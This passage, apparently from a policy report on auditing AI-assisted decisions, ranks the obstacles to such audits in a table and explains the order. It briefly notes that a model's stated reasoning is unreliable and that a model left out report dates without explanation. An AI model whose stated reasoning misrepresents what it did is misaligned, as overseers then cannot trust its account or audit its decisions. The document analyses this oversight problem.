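The table lists the obstacles from easiest to hardest to remove. The order is a judgement, and a command with unusually good or bad relations with its suppliers might rank them differently.

| Obstacle | What would do most to remove it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Too few auditors | Money, and leaders willing to fill the posts | A shortage of cleared specialists |
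| Records held by suppliers | Money and firm contract terms | The supplier's internal workings |
| Changing models and databases | Engineering, plus money to keep old versions | Small differences between runs |
| The log as a security risk | Engineering | Spies and successful hackers |
| Work outside the system | Political will to punish senior offenders | Private conversations and cautious entries |
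| Secrecy | Political will in each government involved | Sources too sensitive for most auditors |
| Unreliable stated reasoning | Engineering that does not yet exist | Unknown |

Secrecy ranks below off-system work because one minister can enforce a messaging rule, while opening a shared log requires the agreement of several agencies and perhaps several countries. Unreliable reasoning comes last because neither money nor an order from senior leaders can fix it today, and because it does the least damage to an audit. Investigators need to see the log to establish that nobody opened the nine warehouse reports, but they don't need to know why the model left out the reports' dates.
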